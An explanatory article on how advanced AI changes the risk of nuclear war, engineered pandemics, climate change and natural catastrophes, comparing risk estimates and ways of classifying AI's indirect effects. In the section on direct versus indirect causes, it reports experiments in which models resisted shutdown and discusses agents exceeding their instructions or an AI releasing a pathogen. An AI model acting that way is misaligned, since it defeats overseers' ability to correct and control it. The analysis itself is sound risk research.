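# How advanced AI raises or lowers the risk of nuclear, biological, climate and natural catastrophes

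## What it means for AI to raise or lower other catastrophic risks

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can indirectly change the probability or severity of catastrophes with other direct causes, such as nuclear wars and pandemics. For example, an AI system might shorten the time a general has to judge a missile warning, or help a laboratory identify a new virus a week sooner. These effects are separate from the better-known worry that AI systems might seek power or escape human control.

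In biology, the same AI ability can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins, which helps researchers design vaccines and drugs. In *The Precipice Revisited*, the philosopher Toby Ord notes that biologists had worked out about 50,000 protein structures before AlphaFold, which has since supplied 200 million. Ord sees no direct effect on humanity's survival from this. But faster biology may create new dangers sooner and leave less time to prepare for them, and chatbots may make it easier for a malicious person to learn how to engineer and release a pathogen. Very few people want to do that, but Ord argues that as more people become able to, the chance that one of them would do it grows.

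AI raises or lowers a risk if it makes the danger greater or smaller than it would have been had AI been absent, weaker or slower to arrive. A change in the danger is easily confused with a change in what people know about it. Ord separates the two in the case of climate change. Cuts in emissions reduced the danger. When the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change narrowed its likely range for the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would produce, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, the danger stayed the same; scientists had learned that the worst outcomes had always been less likely than they thought. An AI model that sharpened a climate forecast would likewise improve knowledge of the risk, and would lower the risk only once somebody acted on the forecast.

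### Catastrophes, hazards and factors

An existential catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential through extinction, permanent oppression or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. A global catastrophe does severe harm across the world, whether or not humanity can recover. Covid-19 was a global catastrophe but not an existential one. In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord says that an existential catastrophe happens when humanity passes the point of no return, which may come long before most of the deaths. If warming this century made a collapse centuries later unavoidable, the existential catastrophe would happen this century.

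A hazard is what directly causes the damage. The hazards relevant here are nuclear war, pandemics (natural or engineered), climate change, and natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanic eruptions.

Two more terms come from Ord's *The Precipice* (2020). A risk factor raises the probability of catastrophe, whether or not it could cause one directly, and a security factor lowers that probability. Ord suggests better education as a possible security factor. The usual example of a risk factor is war between great powers. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) explains that such a war might not itself end humanity's prospects, but could push the countries involved to use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or to fund the invention of worse ones. Climate change is both a hazard and a risk factor, because it could do catastrophic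 damage directly and also strains the governments that have to deal with other threats.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen apply the idea to AI. They hypothesize that effects that researchers have already documented, such as mass surveillance and a growing sense of an arms race between states, can raise existential risk even if nobody builds a machine with human-level general intelligence. They say they mostly leave AI's benefits aside, so they cover AI as a risk factor but say little about it as a security factor. A general-purpose technology can be both a risk factor and a security factor for the same hazard.

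Ord also thinks the concept of a risk factor is dangerous to spread, because almost anything that matters to society affects catastrophic risk somehow, and people can use the label to justify whatever they already wanted to work on. This warning is quite relevant to AI, since it is easy to think of a plausible way AI could affect the risk of nuclear war but much harder to show that the effect is large.

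### How large the underlying risks are

In *The Precipice*, Ord gives personal estimates of the chance that various hazards will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. The estimates are rough orders of magnitude, and Ord says each could easily be three times too high or too low. The last column shows how large a change of one tenth in each risk would be.

| Hazard | Ord's estimate for the century | As a percentage | One tenth of it, in percentage points |
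|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% | 0.33 |
| All natural risks together | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.001 |

Ord's total of 1 in 6 also includes unforeseen dangers and a 1 in 10 chance of catastrophe from unaligned AI, where AI is itself the hazard. The total assumes that humanity will respond to these threats as they become obvious. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that it would be about 1 in 3 if people mostly went on ignoring the threats.

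The estimate for natural risks is low because *Homo sapiens* has lasted for roughly 2,000 centuries. If the natural risk of extinction had been 1% per century, the chance of surviving that long would be about two in a billion (0.99^2000). So the natural risk must be far below 1% per century, provided it has not been rising. No such record exists for nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens. Ord rates the risk from engineered pandemics much higher than that from natural ones (1 in 30 against 1 in 10,000), mainly because a weapons programme or a murderous cult could aim to kill as many people as possible, whereas evolution favours deadlier germs only so far as killing the host helps them spread.

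The figures date from 2020. Ord now thinks the risk from climate change is lower, because emissions are well below the worst path scientists once modelled and extreme warming looks less likely. He thinks nuclear risk is higher, because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, a collapse in funding for work on arms control and the prospect of a new arms race. His original nuclear figure was so low partly because he knew of no scientific pathway by which an all-out war with the arsenals of the time would end in extinction, and larger arsenals would weaken that reassurance.

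### Objections to the numbers

Other people's estimates of these risks vary widely. Aird (2020) collected them in a public database. For engineered pandemics, Ord's 3% is close to the 2% median from a 2008 conference on catastrophic risk, but James Fodor, in a critique of Ord's book, estimated 0.0002%, more than 10,000 times lower, and asked readers not to take the number very seriously. For nuclear war, the conference median was 1%, ten times Ord's figure, while a 2015 report by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong gave 0.005%. Some of the gap exists because some people estimated the risk of extinction and others the risk of any permanent loss of humanity's potential. Aird cautions that agreement between estimates may mean little, because many of the estimators had talked to one another or seen each other's figures.

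A more basic objection is that nobody has the data to estimate such risks. An insurer can price a driver's risk because many similar drivers have had accidents before. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that forecasts of catastrophe from AI have no comparable class of past events to draw on. This objection applies more to some other hazards than to others. Astronomers have found an estimated 95% of the near-Earth asteroids between one and ten kilometres across, and can say how often one larger than ten kilometres would strike (about once in 150 million years). But how many people would survive the impact is a guess, as is nearly every step in estimating the risk from engineered pandemics.

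Careful forecasting has not resolved the disagreement about these risks. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, debated them for months. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median specialist ended at a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster at 1%. Few people changed their minds, despite cash rewards for persuading others. The results so far don't show whom to believe either. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that accuracy on the first 38 questions to come due had almost no correlation with a person's views on long-run risk. The public's estimates also depend on how the question is worded. In a related survey, asking for odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages lowered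 people's estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million.

Ranking many risks by error-prone estimates adds a further distortion, because the risk ranked highest will tend to be one that was overestimated. Statisticians call this the optimiser's curse, and it gives some reason to doubt the estimate for the top risk on any such list.

Much of the evidence about AI holds despite these objections. A trial can show that a chatbot helps novices with laboratory work, regardless of how likely a pandemic is to cause extinction. But it is hard to decide which of AI's effects deserve the most attention without a rough sense of how large they are.

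### Why a small change to a large risk can matter more

A small proportional change in a large risk can affect total risk more than eliminating a small one. If AI raised the risk from engineered pandemics by a tenth, the chance of existential catastrophe this century would rise by a third of a percentage point on Ord's estimates. Eliminating nuclear war would lower it by a tenth of a point, and eliminating every natural hazard would lower it by a hundredth.

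Similar arithmetic counts against dramatic scenarios in which two disasters coincide. Ord considers a 1 in 20 chance of extreme warming that would multiply some other danger by ten. If the other danger is a natural pandemic, at 1 in 10,000, the extra risk is less than 0.005 percentage points, because the warming is unlikely and the risk it multiplies is small. AI already exists and is widely used, so its effects don't depend on an unlikely event happening first, and some of them may affect the largest risks in the table.

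But the conclusion depends on which risks are large. A reader's comment beneath the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement gives the superforecasters' median estimates of the risk of extinction by 2100 as 0.074% from nuclear war and 0.01% from engineered pathogens. On those figures, a 10% relative increase in the risk from engineered pathogens would add 0.001 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and eliminating nuclear war would subtract 74 times as much. Someone who accepts Ord's ranking will therefore look first at how AI affects biological risk, while someone who accepts the superforecasters' ranking will start with nuclear weapons. Neither ranking has evidence that would make the other unreasonable.

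### What AI can do now, and where it could act

How far AI can shift any of these risks depends on its abilities, which are considerable by late 2026. The strongest systems do original research. They have solved famous open problems in mathematics, and they carry out a growing share of the research at the companies that build them. They also work as agents, planning and completing long tasks with software tools, alone or in large teams, and they often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They can out-persuade expert human debaters in conversation, and they can find and exploit software flaws well enough that developers restrict access to some models. Much of this came sooner than forecasters expected. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal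 standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so.

These abilities could affect the four groups of hazard in several ways. AI may speed up the invention of both weapons and protections, while lawmakers work no faster than before. In biology, it can reduce the skill an attacker needs, and it can help defenders detect an outbreak and develop a vaccine. In a nuclear crisis, faster analysis could expose a false alarm or push leaders into deciding before they understand the situation. Data centres use a great deal of electricity, some of it from fossil fuels, though AI may also help other industries cut their emissions.

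AI could also affect these risks by changing how institutions work. Governments could use AI to notice threats and carry out decisions, or could lose power to the technology companies they are supposed to regulate. During an emergency, the public and its leaders may come to depend on AI systems that can inform them well or mislead them at scale. Rivalry over AI could damage relations between states that need each other's help against pandemics and nuclear war, while better monitoring could make it easier for them to trust an agreement. Once a catastrophe has begun, AI might help maintain food and power supplies, unless the catastrophe has also disabled the data centres people had come to rely on.

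## Ways of classifying AI's indirect effects

Analysts sort AI's effects on other catastrophes in at least four ways. They can trace the paths from AI to each hazard, divide a disaster into stages, separate effects on attackers from effects on weaknesses and damage, or ask whether anyone meant harm or made a mistake. The choice of method affects which remedies people look for and whether they count the same danger twice.

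### Paths from AI to each hazard

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen draw a diagram that runs from current AI to the established sources of existential risk, through the parts of society that AI changes: relations between states, between states and companies, and between states and citizens, along with cybersecurity and social media. It also includes two general risk factors, the diversion of resources away from other dangers and poor political decisions. Seven kinds of arrows connect these parts. In the table, AGI (artificial general intelligence) means a system with at least human-level general ability.

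| Kind of arrow | Starts from | Leads to |
|---|---|---|
| AI arms race | Relations between states | Unaligned AGI; diverted resources |
| Great-power war | Relations between states | Nuclear and biological risk |
| Malicious use | AI itself | Biological risk; social media |
| Emissions from training AI | AI itself | Environmental risk |
| Surveillance | Relations between states and citizens | Lasting repressive regimes |
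| Lobbying and regulation | Relations between states and companies | Poor political decisions |
| Changes in public behaviour | Social media | Biological and environmental risk; poor political decisions |

Most of the paths from AI to these catastrophes are indirect. For instance, rivalry over AI could lead to a war between great powers, in which one of them could use nuclear weapons that don't use AI. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen don't link cybersecurity directly to any hazard. They think that if AI makes hacking easier, this matters for existential risk only because it worsens relations between states. They expect AI to have little effect on natural risks beyond its general effects on society.

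The diagram is useful for finding mechanisms that a list of hazards would miss, but less useful for ranking them. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen tentatively judge relations between states the most important area for research, because interstate tensions affect five of their six sources of risk, while surveillance affects only one. But they call such deductions "speculative at best", since counting arrows doesn't measure their strength.

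The arrows also do not show whether an effect raises or lowers risk. AI could help two rivals check each other's compliance with a treaty, or it could set them against each other. Both effects would act on the same relationship, but Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen set benefits aside, so only the harm appears. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, by Turchin and Denkenberger, partly fills this gap by listing the absence of AI as a possible cause of catastrophe, because some other danger might go uncontrolled without it.

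### Prevention, response and resilience

AI may affect one stage of a disaster and leave the others alone. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), describe three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, and response stops it from becoming global. Resilience stops a global catastrophe from killing everyone or leaving survivors who eventually die out. The probability that a given danger causes extinction is therefore

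p = c × g × e

where c is the probability that it causes a catastrophe at all, g is the probability that the catastrophe becomes global once it has started, and e is the probability that it ends in extinction once it is global. Because g and e are conditional on the stage before, the multiplication is valid even if the stages influence one another.

Suppose c is 0.5, g is 0.2 and e is 0.01. The risk of extinction is then 0.001, or 1 in 1,000. Halving any of the three numbers halves the risk, because the risk is their product. Subtracting 0.005 from e also halves the risk, but subtracting 0.005 from c lowers it by only 1%, because c is much larger.

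This makes it possible to combine effects that point in opposite directions. If AI made a pandemic 20% more likely to start but 20% less likely to spread worldwide, the risk of extinction would fall by 4% (1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96) if e stayed the same. It might not, because a change at one stage can affect another. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of travel restrictions that slow a pandemic but also slow research on a treatment.

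The same proportional change may also be much harder to achieve in one factor than in another. If a large asteroid hits the Earth and does damage, the damage will almost certainly be global, so g is close to 1 and there may be no way to halve it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would spend the money on deflecting asteroids and protecting food production instead.

Another classification sorts dangers by how they start, spread and finish. An engineered pandemic released by terrorists is malicious in origin, cascades from person to person, and reaches everyone because people carry it with them. A nuclear war that begins with a false alarm is accidental in origin. It spreads through "leverage", meaning that a few people can set off enormous damage in one step, and it could kill the survivors by ruining the climate they need to grow food.

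Most of AI's indirect effects are what Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call underlying risk factors, which weaken defences against catastrophe. Their example is the deadliest accident in aviation history, a collision between two planes on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had forced planes to divert there, and the congestion kept them from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off. AI could likewise weaken a safeguard against a disaster it had no part in starting.

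The formula covers only extinction, so it leaves out the permanent surveillance state that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen include, which would be an existential catastrophe without killing anyone.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Security agencies often describe risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a think-tank report based on workshops with more than 300 participants, applies this model to AI. Threat means the actors who could cause harm, and the report splits it into intent × capability. Vulnerability means the weaknesses that let the harm happen, and consequence means the resulting damage.

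The model helps people decide where to intervene. Vaccination against polio made people less vulnerable and reduced the threat from the virus without eliminating it. Hotlines between nuclear powers made them less vulnerable to misunderstanding, and treaties such as New START limited the possible consequences of a war by capping the size of arsenals. The Federation of American Scientists argues that defenders often have the most control over vulnerability, because it results from choices they and their institutions made.

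AI can change all three terms at once by giving an attacker new abilities, making a defender's systems harder to understand, and leaving less time to contain a failure. This makes the terms hard to multiply. The Federation of American Scientists calls the model a heuristic rather than a literal equation, partly because attackers adapt to defences and the damage from one event can change how people behave before the next. The product wouldn't be a probability anyway, because consequence is an amount of harm.

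### Accident, misuse and structural risk

Another way to sort AI's effects is by who, if anyone, did something wrong. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, noted that most analysts divided risks from AI into misuse, where a person uses a system unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structural risk, in which AI changes people's circumstances so that even competent and well-meaning people feel pressure to make dangerous choices.

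Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate structural risk with the railways before the First World War. Interlocking timetables meant that European armies had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and according to a prominent but disputed account, this helped cause the war. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. To identify structural causes, Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest imagining that one person had behaved differently. If the risk would have been about the same, its cause is probably structural.

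This category suits indirect effects well, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that it could include benefits too. But it overlaps with the other two. For example, when a self-driving Uber car killed someone in 2018, the crash was an accident with structural causes. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake and that engineers had turned off the emergency brake. The engineers were under pressure to impress a new chief executive, and they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors.

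*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* warns that defining structural risks as those in which structural causes are especially important gives the category vague boundaries. People also disagree about what the labels "accident", "misuse" and "structural" imply. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah says that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Another commenter places harm from negligence somewhere between accident and misuse. The three labels are probably more useful as a checklist of causes to investigate than as categories for counting risks.

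### One warning tool under four schemes

Suppose a nuclear-armed state adopts an AI tool that detects possible missile launches sooner, and its leaders come to expect a decision in three minutes instead of ten. The four schemes describe the danger quite differently.

In Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's diagram, the only specific path to nuclear war goes through relations between states. A state's AI tool therefore counts as adding to the risk if it makes a rival nervous, or if an arms race led the state to adopt it. The diagram has no obvious path for a false alarm that happens outside a crisis, between states on reasonable terms. It also has no obvious path for the possibility that the tool would expose a false alarm, since that would be a benefit.

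Under the three-layer scheme, how the tool's effect is classified depends on when the warning comes. If it comes in peacetime and leaders launch by mistake, the tool has weakened prevention and raised c. If a conventional war is already under way, the catastrophe has started, and a hasty decision to use nuclear weapons would make it global, so the tool would have weakened response and raised g.

The Federation of American Scientists discusses early warning and shorter decision times under both vulnerability and consequence, so someone who scored the terms separately could easily count the same tool twice. False alarms also show why nobody should take the multiplication literally. If the supposed attacker has no intention of attacking, intent is zero, which makes threat and the whole product zero, even though the state that received the alarm may be about to start a nuclear war.

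Zwetsloot and Dafoe classify AI risks by what goes wrong. An AI tool that mistakes a satellite launch for a missile causes an accident, but the risk is structural if the tool works perfectly and leaders rush because they believe their rivals can decide just as fast.

These differences lead to different remedies. Someone who sees an accident will want better testing. Someone who sees a structural risk will want an agreement between rivals, because a state that slowed down alone might feel less safe. Someone who thinks in layers will look for extra checks before a launch and ways to stop a war that has already begun. The remedies are compatible, and a government with such a tool would probably want all of them.

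### The boundary between direct and indirect

It is harder to say where AI stops contributing to another hazard and becomes the hazard itself. Three cases involving the same pathogen show why. In the first, a person uses AI to make the pathogen. In the second, an AI agent running laboratory work makes it without being asked to, and the pathogen then escapes. In the third, an AI releases it deliberately.

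| Case | Causal diagram | Three layers | Threat, vulnerability, consequence | Accident, misuse, structural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person uses AI | Arrow from AI to biological risk | Malicious origin | Human threat with more capability | Misuse |
| Agent exceeds its instructions | No clear place, unless the agent is an AGI | Accident if people foresaw the danger, "unseen" if they didn't | Weak oversight that produces a threat | Accident, perhaps with structural causes |
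| AI releases it deliberately | Unaligned AGI, a separate hazard | "Unseen" origin | AI as the threat | Accident |

In the last row, even a deliberate attack by an AI system counts as an accident under Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definitions, because the system behaves in a way its makers didn't intend and no person misuses it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use "unseen" for dangers that the people responsible don't know about. In 2020 they applied it to a hostile AI agent, because nobody then knew of a learning algorithm that could behave that way. The label no longer fits well, because models with broad goals have chosen harmful steps, including resisting shutdown, in controlled experiments described by the Federation of American Scientists. Critics object that the artificial set-ups may have encouraged this behaviour, but developers have still had warning of the danger.

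The middle row is also difficult, but for a different reason: an agent can exceed its instructions without a malicious person or unaligned AGI, the two cases Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen provide for. The Federation of American Scientists handles this case best, with a category for weaknesses in training, oversight or access that turn an AI system into a threat. It compares such a system to an employee who uses valid credentials to do damage.

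Even the first row is open to dispute. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats the AI model's dangerous capability as the hazard and the attack as a first-order effect of AI. Its second-order effects are consequences of other consequences, such as political instability after automation causes mass unemployment. If the hazard is instead whatever does the damage, the pathogen is the hazard and AI's contribution is indirect. By that test alone, all three cases are indirect, including the one in which an AI tries to kill people.

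It therefore helps to ask who chose the harmful act as well as what did the damage. Turchin and Denkenberger sort AI catastrophes partly this way. They put the use of AI in dangerous biotechnology under human terror. They put an AI that causes a catastrophe in order to escape its makers under non-aligned AI, which they treat as a failure in the relationship between an AI and its creators. A reasonable rule is to call AI's effect indirect when people make the harmful choice with its help, and direct when the AI makes the choice itself. The agent that exceeds its instructions still falls in between, because people gave it the task and the access but didn't choose the result.

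The choice of rule can considerably change each category's total. Ord's estimates for the century were 10% for unaligned AI and about 3.3% for engineered pandemics. Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of the 10% consists of scenarios in which an AI releases a pathogen. Moving those two percentage points to the pandemic category would raise it to about 5.3% and lower the AI category to 8%, without changing the overall risk. Counting them in both categories would overstate the overall risk by two points.

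Including those scenarios would also change the estimate of AI's indirect effect, adding two points to the risk from pandemics before counting any help AI gives human attackers. Without them, the estimate would include only the risk from that help. Two analysts could therefore agree about every scenario and still publish very different figures for how much AI raises biological risk. To make the figures comparable, they would have to list deliberate releases and runaway agents separately and count each once.

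## Measuring how much of a risk is due to AI

Analysts who agree on which scenarios to count still have to decide how much of the risk comes from AI. A terrorist who used a chatbot to plan an attack, for example, might have managed it without one. The usual approach is to estimate how much risk would remain if a factor such as AI were absent or weaker.

### Ord's counterfactual test

Ord took the idea from global health, where researchers count ill health by disease but also ask how much of it would disappear if nobody smoked. For a risk factor, Ord's test compares the probability of existential catastrophe as things stand with the probability if the factor were at its lowest achievable level. For a security factor, the comparison is with its highest achievable level. If X is an existential catastrophe within the next century and f is the level of the factor, then

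risk a risk factor adds = P(X | f as it is now) − P(X | f at its lowest)

risk a security factor could still remove = P(X | f as it is now) − P(X | f at its highest)

Ord's main example is war between great powers. He told Wiblin and colleagues that ruling out such a war for a century would, at a guess, remove about a tenth of all existential risk. He puts the total risk at 1 in 6, so a tenth of it is about 1.7 percentage points. The risk would fall because countries would cooperate more easily and build fewer weapons, so the threat of war adds to the risk even if no war happens.

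This puts risk factors and hazards in the same unit. The threat of great-power war adds about eight times as much risk as Ord estimates for nuclear war, climate change and natural hazards combined, although some of the nuclear risk is counted on both sides. He guesses that climate change adds between 0.1 and 1 percentage point as a risk factor, compared with 0.1 as a hazard.

80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* puts the chance of an existential catastrophe directly due to war in the next century at 0.05% to 2%. Ord's figure is near the top of that range and more than 30 times the bottom. The two estimates may measure slightly different things, because Ord's includes the effects of rivalry in peacetime.

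AI fits the test less well than war does, because it can be both a risk factor and a security factor. Ord recognises that some quantities raise risk over part of their range and lower it over another part. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk from pandemics is 3% with no AI, 2% with AI that can detect outbreaks but can't design viruses, and 4% with AI that can do both. If AI can do both, removing it altogether would lower the risk by one percentage point, but limiting it to detection would lower the risk by two. Because the risk in this example is lowest at an intermediate level of AI, subtracting the risk without AI from the risk with it gives a poor picture of AI's effect.

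### Choosing the baseline

A world without AI is no longer achievable, so the "lowest achievable level" of AI is open to argument. A historian might reasonably compare the present with a world in which AI was never invented. A government considering a slowdown needs to compare fast progress with slow progress, and a regulator needs to compare AI with and without safeguards. These comparisons can give very different estimates of how much risk is due to AI.

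The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts from May and June 2026. The institute asked them for the chance of a global catastrophe, defined as the death of over a tenth of the world's population within five years, under slow and rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030.

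| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of all catastrophic risk this century | About 30% | 67% |

Rapid AI progress adds eight percentage points of AI-related risk by 2100 compared with slow progress, and ten compared with no AI at all, since a world without AI can't have an AI-related catastrophe. The size of the effect also depends on the end date. Compared with slow progress, rapid progress multiplies the risk by five up to 2100 but by about twelve up to 2030.

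The last row doesn't quite answer Ord's question of how much risk is due to AI. Forecasters who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. On that view, almost any future nuclear war would count as AI-related, including one that would have happened anyway, which Ord's test would exclude. Other forecasters rejected that premise and considered the dangers that don't involve AI substantial.

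The medians also give a rough hint about AI's indirect effects. In the rapid scenario, the median forecast for a catastrophe from any cause was 15%, which leaves about 5% for causes other than AI. In the slow scenario, a median forecast of 2% for AI-caused catastrophe and a median AI share of 30% imply a total risk of about 7%, which also leaves about 5% for other causes. So the experts do not seem to expect rapid AI to make other catastrophes much rarer. The comparison is rough because the institute calculated each person's share separately, and dividing one median by another doesn't generally give the median share. The institute also left AI's benefits for its next survey, and the experts might have answered differently if they had considered those benefits first.

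### Why separate contributions may not add up

Ord warns that the contributions of different factors overlap, so they need not add up to the total risk. If great-power war had already been eliminated, eliminating another factor might reduce the risk by less than it would have alone.

Suppose the risk of some catastrophe is 10% when two factors are present, say military AI and tension between great powers. The risk would be 4% if either one were removed and 2% if both were. Removing either factor alone lowers the risk by six percentage points, but removing both lowers it by only eight, because some of the risk requires both factors and removing either one eliminates it. An analyst who attributed six points to each factor would account for twelve points of risk when the total is only ten.

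One way to divide the eight points between AI and the tension is a Shapley split, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley. It averages how much removing each factor lowers the risk, across every order in which the factors could be removed. Removing AI first lowers the risk by six points, and removing the tension next lowers it by two more. If the tension is removed first, removing AI lowers the risk by only two points. AI's average is four points, and so is the tension's, which adds up to eight.

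The split can hide information a decision-maker needs. In the second column below, either factor alone is nearly enough to cause the danger.

| | Factors amplify each other | Either factor is nearly enough |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with both present | 10% | 10% |
| Risk with one removed | 4% | 9% |
| Risk with both removed | 2% | 2% |
| Points saved by removing one | 6 | 1 |
| Points saved by removing both | 8 | 8 |
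| Shapley share of each factor | 4 | 4 |

AI's Shapley share is four points in both columns. But if a government restricted military AI and could do nothing about the tension, it would lower the risk by six points in the first column and one in the second. The Shapley split is better for apportioning responsibility among several causes, but choosing a policy requires an estimate of how much that policy would change the risk, given what everyone else is likely to do.

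### When AI helps both attack and defence

AI can raise the risk at one stage of a disaster and lower it at another. If the three layers of defence leave a 1% chance each year that a catastrophe starts, a 10% chance that it then becomes global, and a 1% chance that it then causes extinction, the annual risk of extinction is 1 in 100,000.

Suppose AI makes attacks easier and triples the first number, while better detection halves the second. The risk becomes 3% × 5% × 1%, or 1.5 in 100,000, so AI has raised it by half. The size of the effect depends on the outcome measured. AI has tripled the number of catastrophes that start, but global catastrophes and extinction have each become only one and a half times as likely.

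The order in which the two improvements arrive also affects the total risk. If the defensive one comes first, the annual risk halves to 0.5 in 100,000 until the offensive one arrives. If the offensive one comes first, the risk triples until the defensive one arrives. With a gap of five years, the total risk over ten years is about 10 in 100,000 if the defensive improvement comes first, the same as without AI, and 22.5 in 100,000 if the offensive one does. An analyst who looked only at the final year would miss this difference, because by then the annual risk is the same in both cases.

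### Expert estimates for AI-enabled epidemics

Estimates of how much of a risk is due to AI are rare. The most direct attempt is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, which reports a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, then revised their estimates for 13 scenarios about what large language models, the systems behind chatbots, might be able to do.

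| Scenario | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No condition (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards combine two policies. In the first, AI companies protect their models against "jailbreaks" (tricks for getting round a model's restrictions) and keep the models' inner workings private so that nobody can remove the protections. In the second, the law requires companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The superforecasters and the experts gave similar answers to the capability scenarios.

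On these medians, AI that can teach half of non-experts to make influenza adds 0.95 percentage points to the annual risk without safeguards and 0.1 points with them. The second figure probably understates AI's contribution, because screening DNA orders would also stop some attackers who don't use AI. AI's contribution should therefore be measured against a world with screening but without the AI. For example, if screening alone would have cut the baseline from 0.3% to 0.2%, AI would be adding 0.2 points.

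The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% is also hard to interpret. Someone who learns that AI has matched the virologists on a test will also infer that AI is advancing quickly in general, and may raise the estimate for that reason. The rise therefore combines the effect of that one ability with the effect of other AI advances the forecaster expects to accompany it. And the 0.3% isn't a forecast for a world without AI, because the experts already had some AI progress in mind when they gave it.

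One of the scenarios has since come true. The Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the virologists by April 2025, which most participants had not expected until after 2030. Taken literally, the experts' answers now imply an annual risk of 1.5% unless safeguards bring it down. But the experts may have overrated the test. If they expected AI to take years to pass it, they may have assumed that an AI able to do so would be far more capable in other ways than o3 was.

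It is also unclear how well such panels represent expert opinion. *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics* dismisses another survey because its few respondents hadn't finished their education and the organisers had picked people already worried about existential risk. The 2025 panel is stronger, since 78% of its experts had some kind of doctorate and more than half had worked in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Still, the institute recruited partly from AI-biosecurity workshops and biosecurity think tanks, which are likely to attract worried people.

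GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* instead uses AI models' test results to estimate expected deaths per year from epidemics started by lone attackers. Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave similar medians, though all were highly uncertain. Expected deaths take account of an epidemic's severity, whereas a threshold of 100,000 deaths treats an outbreak that kills 100,001 people the same as one that kills a billion. Neither measure gives the chance of an existential catastrophe, so neither can be entered directly in Ord's table.

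### Scoring the direction of an effect

Where analysts have too little evidence for numbers, they sometimes break a risk into parts and judge which way each part will move. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, did this for civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts that aren't fought between great powers. They asked whether more of these conflicts would raise catastrophic risk as AI advances. For terrorism they used the model

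expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

and judged how likely each term was to rise, in the vocabulary of British intelligence assessments. On that scale "unlikely" means 25–35%, "a realistic possibility" 40–50%, "likely or probable" 55–75% and "highly likely" 80–90%.

| Route to greater harm | Attempt rate | Success rate | Severity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills spread from war zones | Unlikely | Highly likely | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
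| AI helps plan attacks | Likely or probable | Likely or probable | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI helps groups coordinate | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Low |

The first row rests on evidence that armed groups learn from wars. For example, cartel operatives reportedly joined Ukraine's International Legion to train with drones, though drone attacks by Mexican cartels had already risen from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022. Human skill has spread this way so far, and Kempkey and colleagues are extrapolating when they suggest that AI capabilities will follow. For the second row, they cite several attacks and plots in 2025 whose planners used AI, but find little evidence that AI improved the results.

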